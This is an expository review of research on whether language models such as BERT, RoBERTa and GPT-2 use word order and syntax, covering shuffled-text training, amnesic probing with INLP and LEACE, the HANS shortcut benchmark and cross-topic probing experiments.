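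| Task | Natural text | Shuffled chunks of four | Shuffled words | Randomly drawn words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 61.6 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 56.1 |
| BoolQ | 77.6 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
| ReCoRD | 73.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 31.0 |
| WiC | 67.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| WSC | 73.5 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 59.5 | 55.7 | 51.7 |

In a WSC-style sentence such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him," both names fit the topic equally well, so the reader has to know who explained the theory to whom. On WSC, the model trained on shuffled words did no better than the one trained on randomly drawn words. But on ReCoRD, co-occurrence accounts for 30 points and natural order for another 12. Ravishankar and colleagues note that the makers of ReCoRD and WinoGrande filtered out examples that a model could solve with simple cues, which may be why order matters more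 in those datasets than in GLUE.

They also examined grammatical links by distance. The model trained on shuffled words came closest to the model trained on natural text on links between neighbouring words, as expected if it had learned local order from the leaks. Word analogies gave a less consistent result. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) retested the same family of models on analogies and found only slight differences between training on natural text and on the various shuffles, but a substantial drop in performance without position vectors.

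### When syntactic attention appears

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tracked how BERT learns syntax during normal training. Earlier work had found that some of BERT's attention heads, the units that each compute their own attention weights, specialise in grammatical relations. For example, one head may connect verbs to their objects, and another may connect nouns to their adjectives. Chen and colleagues trained BERT-base three times from different random starting points and regularly measured how many grammatical links they could recover from attention alone.

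Syntactic attention appeared abruptly, during a steep drop in prediction error between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The model's accuracy on BLiMP, the collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, began to rise sharply only afterwards.

One event following another doesn't establish that it depends on it, so the researchers intervened. They changed the quantity that training minimises to

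prediction error + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ discourages syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps. Lower prediction error is better, and guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction error | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
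| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention prevented the sharp rise in BLiMP scores, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs this attention to acquire complex grammar. The suppressed model still scored well above chance, so it must have learned some grammar in another way. Its GLUE score fell by only 0.05, which fits the finding that those tasks make limited demands on syntax. Part of the damage may come from losing nearby context in general. Almost half of the grammatical links in newspaper text join neighbouring words, so penalising syntactic attention often penalises attention to neighbouring words.

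Encouraging syntactic attention did not improve the model's grammar and made it worse at predicting words. When syntactic attention was suppressed, the error began to fall sharply at about 6,000 steps, well before syntactic attention normally appears, so the model had learned some other useful strategy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats the text more like an unordered collection of words. This would fit the idea that BERT can make early progress by learning which words occur together, but they did not establish what the strategy was.

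Briefly suppressing syntactic attention with a penalty slightly lowered the prediction error, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When the suppression lasted much longer, syntactic attention never suddenly appeared, even after the penalty ended. The worst time to remove the penalty was while the model was adopting the alternative strategy.

### Scrambled languages in decoder models

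Recent studies of scrambled text mostly test whether decoders, which predict the next word, can learn "impossible languages" that break the patterns of human ones. Kallini and colleagues started this line of work in 2024 by altering English, and found that GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. Many of the alterations follow a fixed rule, and *Anything Goes?* (2025), which extends the comparison to other languages, notes that a second rule can undo such a shuffle. The shuffled text therefore keeps the information that the original word order carried, unlike the text that Sinha and colleagues used.

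Studies of small models disagree about how much natural word order matters. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that small GPT-2 models finished training with a prediction error of 0.83 for natural English and 1.81 for reversed English. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), a study of nine languages, concludes that language models fail to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that models learn several impossible languages easily and struggle mainly with shuffles that use a different arbitrary order for each sentence length.

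*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to models with up to 14 billion parameters and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for each altered language than for matching unaltered English.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
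|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker placed four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Even positions first, then odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| New random shuffle for each sentence | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |

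Jia and colleagues infer that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning. The gaps for rule-based alterations shrink with scale, but this could equally mean that larger models are better at learning unfamiliar ordering rules. The random shuffle is a better test of reliance on order because it is the only alteration that destroys order completely. Its gap grows from 33.6% (0.42 bits per token) in the smallest Qwen model to 39.3% (0.48 bits per token) in the largest. Larger models therefore lose slightly more when order is destroyed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they depend on it less.

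The comparison is also limited because the large models had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them on about ten million words of each altered language. The results therefore concern adaptation more than learning from scratch. The model families also tokenize text differently, so comparisons within a family are safer than comparisons between families. Within Qwen, the gap for the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion.

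Other researchers have trained models on data with structure but no topic, the reverse of shuffled text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trains models on artificial sequences before ordinary web text. One kind, the Dyck language, consists of correctly nested brackets, which have dependencies between distant positions. The paper concludes that the benefit of this early training persists at larger scale but does not come from a head start in grammar.

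## Whether models use the structure they encode

A probe can recover information that the model never uses, so researchers need other ways to test for use. They can remove a property from the embeddings and see whether the model's predictions get worse, or test the model on inputs it can classify correctly only by using the property. Removal experiments indicate that BERT relies on part of speech and grammatical number when it fills in missing words. Tests with difficult or scrambled inputs suggest that fine-tuned models often make little use of word order.

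### Encoding what a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on MNLI data in which a particular grammatical property was the same in every pair, so it could not help predict the label. MNLI is an inference benchmark from GLUE in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. To hold tense constant, they kept the 69,652 of its 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They built one similar dataset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on random MNLI samples of equal size.

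They then trained probes on the networks' sentence vectors, using the tense and number tasks from Conneau and colleagues. The table shows probe accuracy in percent for a recurrent network that averages its word vectors. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Training data where it varied | Training data where it was constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
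| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Making a property useless for the task had almost no effect on how well a probe could recover it. Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors the networks started with. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on all of MNLI, starting from random word vectors instead of GloVe lowered the tense score from 82.5% to 61.4%.

The property was not perfectly constant, because the parser's tense labels matched those of the probing task for only 89% of sentences. An artificial task avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant information.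 Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers, but their results still show that high probe accuracy does not imply that a model uses the property.

### How amnesic probing works

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property and measuring the damage. They used a method called iterative null-space projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the embeddings.
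2. Project the embeddings onto the classifier's null space, which means removing the part of each embedding that affects the classifier's scores.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings and repeat, until a classifier does no more than one point better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the projected embeddings to the rest of the model and measure how often it predicts the correct word.
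5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original embeddings and compare the damage.

For a property with two labels, the projection in step 2 is

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

where h is the embedding and w contains the classifier's weights. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers. The first is positive for nouns and negative for verbs, and the second is positive for words about surgery and negative for words about football. A classifier that separates nouns from verbs could learn w = (1, 0).

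| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| scalpel | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| goalkeeper | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| operate | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| dribble | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |

Suppose the vectors for "scalpel" and "operate" differ only along a direction that separates nouns from verbs. Removing that direction makes the two vectors identical, so nothing computed from them can distinguish the noun from the verb, but it leaves the information about topic unchanged. If the removal harms a model's predictions much more than removing a random direction does, the model was probably using the difference between nouns and verbs.

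### What BERT loses

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT-base's final embeddings. The table shows results for masked words, which BERT originally predicted with 57% to 58% accuracy. For the last column, they supplied the correct label for the removed property and retrained the output layer, to check whether losing that property could explain the drop in accuracy. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

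| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct, random removal | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, property supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 71.2 | 11.4 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 20.5 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 13.2 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 | 59.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 31.8 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 | 66.5 |
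| Type of name | 90.7 | 86.1 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 | 60.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 | 61.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 |

The evidence is clearest for the 12 broad parts of speech. Removing information about them lowered BERT's accuracy by 24 points, while removing 240 random directions lowered it by only 2. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words, dropping from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 after. BERT therefore seems to need part of speech to predict that a gap should contain a word like "and". It can still predict many nouns without it, possibly from topic.

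The result for grammatical relations, the property closest to syntax, is inconclusive. INLP counts one direction per label in each round, so its total of 820 exceeds the embedding's 768 dimensions, and hardly anything was left after the removal. When the word was masked, removing random directions did exactly as much damage. When BERT could see the word and only had to reproduce it, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1% after removing grammatical relations and to 12.3% after removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs this information to predict words, but such a small difference is weak support.

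Elazar and colleagues also found that probe accuracy did not track the effect of removal. In the experiment with visible words, the rank correlation between the two was close to zero (p = 0.87). However, six properties are too few to establish that they are unrelated, and the correlation rises to 0.58 after subtracting the damage from random removal. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence, because a probe identified the start of a phrase with 85.5% accuracy, yet removing that information reduced performance by less than one point. They suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries earlier in the network, which fits the finding that removing them had the largest effect in layers 5 to 7.

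Supplying the property again is a weaker control than it appears. A hidden word's correct part of speech is a strong clue that BERT did not have before, so supplying it can raise accuracy above the original level even if the projection also destroyed other useful information.

### When removal takes out the wrong thing

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) object in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the classifier in step 1 may also rely on features that correlate with the property. They prove that this can happen even when the property alone would give perfect accuracy. A linear classifier that maximises the margin between two labels will use a correlated feature if that feature separates the examples closest to the boundary.

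In the example above, suppose that nouns and verbs are equally common, but 80% of nouns are about surgery and 80% of verbs are about football. The classifier gives some weight to topic and learns w = (2, 1). The table shows the result alongside that of LEACE, a newer method.

| Word | Before | After removing (2, 1) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| scalpel | (3, 1) | (0.2, −0.4) | (0, 0.4) |
| goalkeeper | (3, −1) | (1, −2) | (0, −1.6) |
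| operate | (−3, 1) | (−1, 2) | (0, 1.6) |
| dribble | (−3, −1) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (0, −0.4) |

The first round of INLP did not remove part of speech, because the first number is still positive for nouns and negative for verbs. It also damaged the topic information. A model that sorts words by topic, using only the sign of the second number, would now misclassify surgery nouns and football verbs, which make up 80% of the data. An amnesic test would wrongly suggest that this model had been using part of speech. All four vectors now lie on one line, so a second round would reduce them to (0, 0).

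Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real classifiers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise contradictions in MNLI. The training examples either all contained negation words such as "no" or "never" or all lacked them, so the classifier could not learn to rely on negation. They then used INLP to remove negation from its embeddings. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Comparing the damage with that from removing random directions doesn't solve this, because a random direction is unlikely to match the correlated feature.

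*LEACE* (2023) replaces the series of classifiers with a single calculation. It relies on a proof that a linear classifier trained with a standard loss gains nothing from the embedding if and only if every label has the same average embedding. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible, measured by squared distance. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, removes the directions in which the averages differ, and reverses the rescaling. In the example, (x, y) becomes (0, y − 0.2x). Nouns and verbs then both average (0, 0), and the sign of the second number still indicates the topic.

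The new method, LEACE, removed part of speech from BERT by taking out 17 dimensions, while INLP took out 360 and still left some of the information. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated amnesic probing on three properties. In two cases, removing random directions hurt the model more than INLP did. This never happened with LEACE or with mean projection, a simpler method that also equalises the averages.

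LEACE also made it practical to remove part of speech from every layer of a larger model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. An older method raised the error to 3.24, which would have exaggerated the importance of part of speech. LEACE may also have disrupted more than part of speech, because the error of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model rose to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by frequency alone.

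LEACE solves the problem of an unreliable classifier but not that of correlation, because it removes every linear association with the label, including one that exists only because most nouns in the data are about surgery. That is why the topic value of "scalpel" shrinks from 1 to 0.4 in the example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole. Among the surgery words, the noun is at 0.4 and the verb at 1.6, so a classifier can still separate them. Even across all the words, guessing "noun" whenever the second number is positive would be right 80% of the time, because topic predicts part of speech. A model could also use nonlinear traces of the property, which LEACE does not remove.

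*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes checking each removal with separate probes to measure how much of the property remains and how much other properties have changed. The check is useful, but these probes, too, could rely on correlated features.

### Grammatical number as a case of use

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that BERT cannot do without information about grammatical number. In "The sailor who mends the nets ___ to the harbour", BERT has to give "goes" a higher probability than "go" because "sailor" is singular. Using sentences from Wikipedia, the researchers removed number information from BERT's representation of the subject noun or the masked verb, one layer at a time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost.

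| Layer | Number removed from the noun | Number removed from the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing random directions in these layers lowered performance by at most one point. The pattern suggests that the noun's number reaches the verb's position by about layer 8. In later layers, removing it from the verb's position lowers performance, but removing it from the noun's position does not.

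Although this experiment used INLP, it had a better control than random directions. The researchers also applied the noun-trained projection to masked verbs and the verb-trained projection to nouns. Neither had much effect, so BERT must use different directions for grammatical number in nouns and in verbs. These weak effects also make general damage from the projections an unlikely explanation. A feature that correlates with number only in nouns could still contribute, but the timing across layers fits number itself well.

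Lasri and colleagues then blocked attention between words. Preventing the verb from attending to its subject lowered performance by about 10 points, while preventing every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

The experiment shows that BERT uses the subject's number, but it doesn't show how BERT identifies the subject. In many sentences, choosing the nearest noun would be enough to find it. Lasri and colleagues therefore make no claims about BERT's syntactic ability.

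### Sentences that share words but not meaning

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether inference models use syntax when word choice points to the wrong answer. Their dataset, HANS, targets three rules that often work in ordinary data. A model that follows them will answer that the hypothesis follows from the premise in these invented examples, although it doesn't:

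- Lexical overlap (every word of the hypothesis is in the premise): "The nurse was thanked by the surgeon" / "The nurse thanked the surgeon".
- Subsequence (the hypothesis is an unbroken part of the premise): "The nurse near the surgeon smiled" / "The surgeon smiled".
- Constituent (the hypothesis is a complete phrase within the premise): "If the surgeon left, the nurse stayed" / "The surgeon left".

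Topic doesn't help here because both sentences are about the same people and events. McCoy and colleagues found that models trained on MNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on HANS. *UNMASK* (2026), which develops a method for finding shortcuts in classifiers, reports that BERT-base scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. On lexical-overlap pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow, BERT-base scored only 9.5%, with a spread of about ten points, which means it wrongly answered that the hypothesis follows about nine times out of ten.

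BERT's embeddings may contain the information needed to avoid this failure. When Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object of a sentence, they could use probes on the later layers to identify which noun had which role. Fine-tuning on MNLI apparently did not train the classifier to use such information.

### Scrambling the input of a finished model

Sinha and colleagues shuffled the pre-training text, but a simpler test is to scramble the input of a model that has already learned its task. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher list *Out of Order* (2020) and *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) among the studies that found word order had relatively little effect on benchmark performance. The second paper reports that even destructive changes to the input left most predictions unchanged. It concludes that the models have difficulty telling valid text from invalid text, and describes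 simple ways to reduce the problem.

A prediction that stays the same after shuffling is hard to interpret because, as Papadimitriou and colleagues pointed out, word order is often redundant. Suppose the words alone settle the label for 80 of 100 test sentences. A model that ignores word order and a model that uses it whenever it matters can both get those 80 right after shuffling. The two models differ on the other 20 sentences in their normal order. HANS consists of cases like those 20, which makes it a better test of whether a model uses structure.

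### The model, the training data and the benchmark

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher describe two interpretations of the shuffling results. One is that the field needs harder benchmarks, and the other is that models succeed largely through shallow information such as word co-occurrence. Both can be true, because if word choice is enough to do well on a benchmark, training on similar data does little to teach a model to use anything else.

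The debiasing experiment in *UNMASK* supports the view that training is a large part of the problem. *UNMASK* trained BERT-base on MNLI with a method that reduces the reward for using shortcuts. Accuracy on the difficult overlap pairs rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by less than a percentage point. The 54.3% is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and it varied widely between runs. But accuracy on HANS as a whole also rose, from 52.4% to 63.8%, so the model had not merely switched to answering "does not follow" more often.

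Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher cite a 2021 study by Glavaš and Vulić, who found that training BERT on parsing before fine-tuning it for other tasks did not improve its performance on them. This could mean that BERT does not use traditional syntax for those tasks, or that it had already learned the syntax they require.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) compares a fine-tuned RoBERTa with newer models by deleting all nouns or all verbs from the text. This tests dependence on vocabulary rather than on word order. The paper measures how much of a model's performance survives:

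share kept = (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy on complete text − chance)

| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | Share kept without nouns | Share kept without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 50% |

RoBERTa kept almost three quarters of its above-chance performance on MNLI without nouns, so it probably learned cues specific to that benchmark during fine-tuning. On ANLI, a harder inference benchmark, all four models kept only 23% to 26% without nouns. How much a model appears to rely on shortcuts therefore depends on the benchmark. It also depends on the scoring, because models tend to favour one answer when text is missing. Without a correction for this bias, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have kept 22% on MNLI instead of 49%.

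*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports two scores for GPT-4, a 2023 model much larger than BERT, on each rule that HANS targets. Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 96.7% and 100% on lexical overlap, 95.8% and 73.5% on subsequence, and 96.7% and 80.0% on constituent. It therefore did not share BERT's most serious failure, which was on lexical overlap, but it still made errors on the other two rules. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised the lower constituent score to 94.0% but reduced the lower subsequence score to 61.3%.

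## Probing across topics: which models and tasks generalise

Changing the topic barely affects probes for grammatical properties but greatly weakens probes for the position an argument takes. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, compared eight kinds of embedding on both kinds of probe. They also removed information about topic-specific words and repeated the probing after fine-tuning.

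### Eight debates and four tasks

The sentences come from a collection of 25,492 arguments on eight debates, such as gun control, nuclear energy and marijuana legalization. Waldis and colleagues define a topic as the query behind the data, so all the arguments collected for "gun control" belong to one topic. They trained linear probes, which have no hidden layer, on four tasks:

- Dependency: identify the grammatical relation between two words, from 41 labels.
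- Part of speech: choose among 17 labels for a word.
- Named entities: classify a name or number, for example as a person, an organisation or a sum of money, from 17 labels.
- Stance: decide whether the argument is for, against or neutral.

An automatic language-processing program supplied the labels for every task except stance.

For the within-topic condition, the researchers mixed all eight topics and split the sentences at random. For the cross-topic condition, they tested each probe on topics absent from its training data, rotating the topics so that each was tested once. Both conditions used the same amount of training data. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher had trained each probe on a single topic, whereas these probes trained on several, which gave them a better chance of learning a general rule.

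Besides BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GloVe, the study covers four transformers with other designs or training tasks. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, BART learns to restore corrupted text, DeBERTa represents a word's content and position separately, and ELECTRA learns to detect replaced words. The table shows macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, first within topics and then across topics. Macro F1 gives every label equal weight, however rare it is.

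| Embedding | Stance | Named entities | Part of speech | Dependency | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 54.8 / 45.9 | 48.6 / 45.8 | 80.2 / 78.0 | 43.8 / 39.5 | 4.6 |
| BART | 60.8 / 44.4 | 48.7 / 45.3 | 75.4 / 74.1 | 36.5 / 36.9 | 5.1 |
| BERT | 56.9 / 43.0 | 45.4 / 41.6 | 68.5 / 67.5 | 25.4 / 25.6 | 4.6 |
| DeBERTa | 59.8 / 45.8 | 48.8 / 42.4 | 73.7 / 74.6 | 32.8 / 29.9 | 5.2 |
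| RoBERTa | 51.8 / 40.1 | 48.4 / 42.1 | 64.0 / 65.5 | 25.1 / 23.6 | 4.5 |
| ELECTRA | 46.6 / 43.1 | 41.5 / 41.2 | 75.3 / 75.3 | 33.6 / 33.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 | 51.1 / 38.4 | 45.5 / 38.6 | 63.5 / 61.9 | 25.2 / 23.9 | 5.6 |
| GloVe | 41.6 / 34.1 | 43.4 / 37.5 | 26.5 / 26.2 | 12.1 / 11.9 | 3.5 |
| Average loss | 11.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | |

ALBERT and DeBERTa account for three quarters of the loss on dependency, while BERT and BART did slightly better on unfamiliar topics. Measured by accuracy, which gives common labels more weight, the average losses shrink to 0.6 points for dependency, 0.1 for part of speech and 2.4 for named entities. Untrained copies of the seven transformers reached a macro F1 of at most about 7 on dependency and 17 on the other two tasks, so most of what the probes used came from pre-training.

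Waldis and colleagues conclude that semantic tasks generalise less well than syntactic ones, but for named entities most of the loss comes from a single label, sums of money. More than half of the sums of money occur in one topic, and DeBERTa's F1 on them fell from 96.5 within topics to 0 across topics. Because the overall score averages 17 labels, this drop accounts for 96.5 / 17 = 5.7 of the 6.4 points DeBERTa lost. For ALBERT, the same label accounts for 2.3 of 2.8 points. The scores for people and organisations fell by less than two points in both models. On a second dataset of 51,284 tweets about five financial topics, the named-entity score fell by only 0.9 points on average, but the stance score still fell by 9.5.

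The stance result is therefore the main evidence that some tasks depend heavily on topic. The probes' average score fell from 53 to 42, and since random guessing would score about 33, they lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. The same words can support opposite positions in different debates. An appeal to personal freedom usually counts against gun control but in favour of legalizing marijuana, so a rule learned from one debate can give the wrong answer in the other. Reuver, Verberne and colleagues also found that a stance classifier's performance depended on the topic, the stance and the combination of the two (*Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?*, 2021).

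ELECTRA's small average loss is not clear evidence of robustness. Its stance score across topics (43.1) is almost the same as BERT's (43.0), and its loss is small mainly because it scored poorly within topics. ELECTRA also had the smallest loss on the tweets, but the order of the other models changed. ALBERT lost the most, 7.0 points, while RoBERTa lost only 1.4.

### How much do unfamiliar words explain?

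Text on a new topic contains words that were absent from the probe's training data. Waldis and colleagues therefore scored familiar and unfamiliar test items separately for five of the models. An item counts as familiar if the same word, name or word pair occurred in the training data, even in a different sentence.

| Task | Unfamiliar items, within topics | Unfamiliar items, across topics | F1 on unfamiliar items, compared with all items |
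|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 15% | 22% | −1.9 within, −1.7 across |
| Part of speech | 14% | 19% | −15.8 within, −14.0 across |
| Named entities | 35% | 49% | −6.0 within, −5.3 across |

Unfamiliar items are harder, and changing the topic makes them more common. For part of speech, scores are about 16 points lower on unfamiliar items than on familiar ones, and the share of unfamiliar items rises by five percentage points. If F1 averaged like accuracy, this would lower the overall score by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 points, enough to explain the whole loss. The same calculation gives a drop of about one point for named entities and 0.1 for dependency. This rough estimate suggests that new vocabulary explains little of the loss on named entities, which agrees with the evidence about sums of money.

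When the probe has been trained on a topic, any word from that topic it has not seen is usually rare. When it is tested on a new topic, an unfamiliar word may be quite common in that debate, which could be why the penalty for unfamiliar items is slightly smaller across topics.

### Measuring how topic-specific a word is

To test whether the models depend on topical vocabulary, Waldis and colleagues first needed a score for each word. They compared the word's odds inside a topic with its odds in all the other topics combined, and kept the highest value:

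r(w) = max over topics t of log [odds of w in t / odds of w outside t]

The odds of w are the number of times it occurs divided by the total number of times all other words occur. Suppose each of the eight topics contains 10,000 words. "Cannabis" occurs 50 times in the marijuana arguments and 7 times elsewhere, so its odds are 50/9,950 inside the topic and 7/69,993 outside it. The ratio is about 50, and its natural logarithm, the score, is 3.9. "Many" occurs 30 times in every topic, so its ratio is always 1 and its score is 0.

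The researchers sorted words into three groups by this score and trained a classifier to predict the group from a word's embedding. They then used amnesic probing to remove the information the classifier relied on and trained new probes on what remained.

Some of the example words for the three groups do not fit the formula. By the formula, a word that occurs once, in a single topic, should score extremely high, and common words should score lowest. The high group contains words such as "cloning", "wage" and "cannabis", as expected. But the medium group contains words common to most topics, such as "as", "on" and "many", and the low group contains words that hardly occur at all, such as "latitude" and "ignatius". Waldis and colleagues do not explain how rare words ended up in the low group. A classifier trained on these groups could learn to recognise rare words and grammatical words as well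 as topical ones, so removing what it learned may also remove information about frequency and part of speech.

### What removing the information did

The removal hurt RoBERTa and GloVe the most. DeBERTa and ELECTRA also did worse, whereas BERT, BART and ALBERT lost little and sometimes improved, with BART gaining 3.2 points on the dependency task. Waldis and colleagues suggest that these three are more robust because their training was not limited to predicting individual words. They do not claim to have shown a cause, since the models differ in many other ways.

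Their results for individual types of named entity cast doubt on this explanation. The table shows the change in F1 within topics after the removal.

| Type of entity | BERT | BART | DeBERTa | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal numbers ("first") | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −98.1 |
| Nationalities, religious and political groups | −0.1 | 0.0 | −14.4 | −90.6 |
| Sums of money | +28.0 | +0.2 | −7.7 | −24.1 |
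| Organisations | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −2.7 |
| People | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

If the procedure had removed topic information, RoBERTa should have become worse at identifying the names of people and organisations, which Waldis and colleagues consider topic-specific. Its scores on these names hardly changed. Instead, it lost the ability to identify ordinal numbers, which can occur in any debate. Ordinals and nationalities together account for about four fifths of its loss on the nine entity types with published scores. The procedure probably removed something else that ordinals and nationalities share.

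For the models that got worse when topic-specificity was removed, removing random information did less damage, so removing topic-specificity did target something their probes used. For the models that improved, random removal sometimes helped even more, so their gains do not show that topic information had been hurting performance. Waldis and colleagues suggest that removing information can act as regularization, which keeps a probe from fitting its training data too closely.

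The cross-topic scores do not support Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's view that RoBERTa relies on topic more than BERT, although the removal experiment appears to. They based this view partly on RoBERTa's larger topic gap on idioms. RoBERTa and BERT lost almost the same amount on the arguments (4.5 and 4.6 points), and RoBERTa lost less on the tweets (1.4 against 3.6). On the stance of the arguments, the most topic-sensitive task, RoBERTa lost 11.7 points and BERT 13.9. RoBERTa's gap was not larger on the standard probing tasks either, so the difference seems limited to idioms.

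### Larger models and repeated training text

Waldis and colleagues also probed models about 100 times the size of BERT-base. One version of Pythia was trained on deduplicated text, meaning text with repeated documents removed. Its published averages do not match its scores on the four tasks, so the table uses recalculated averages.

| Model | Parameters | All tasks, within / across | Loss | Stance, within / across |
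|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 12 million | 56.9 / 52.3 | 4.6 | 54.8 / 45.9 |
| BART | 121 million | 55.3 / 50.2 | 5.1 | 60.8 / 44.4 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 60.1 / 51.3 | 8.8 | 65.2 / 41.6 |
| Pythia, deduplicated | 12 billion | 63.9 / 57.7 | 6.2 | 66.1 / 50.4 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 60.2 / 53.0 | 7.2 | 66.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 13 billion | 60.6 / 52.0 | 8.7 | 67.2 / 43.2 |

The larger models score higher within topics but lose more on unfamiliar ones, mainly because of stance. Llama 2 loses 22.6 points on stance, 2.6 on dependency and 0.4 on part of speech. Its stance score on unfamiliar topics is slightly lower than that of ALBERT, which has about a thousandth as many parameters.

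This may be because larger models have longer embeddings, rather than because they organise information more by topic. Their embeddings have 5,120 numbers instead of 768, so a linear probe on them has almost seven times as many weights. The probe can then fit more cues that work only in the training debates, which would raise the within-topic score without helping on new topics. Reducing all the embeddings to the same length before probing would test this explanation.

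Deduplicating Pythia's training data reduced its loss from 8.8 to 6.2 points, mostly by improving its cross-topic scores. The two versions have the same design and size, so this comparison is cleaner than most of the others. But it covers only one pair of models, and the experiment does not show why less repetition would help.

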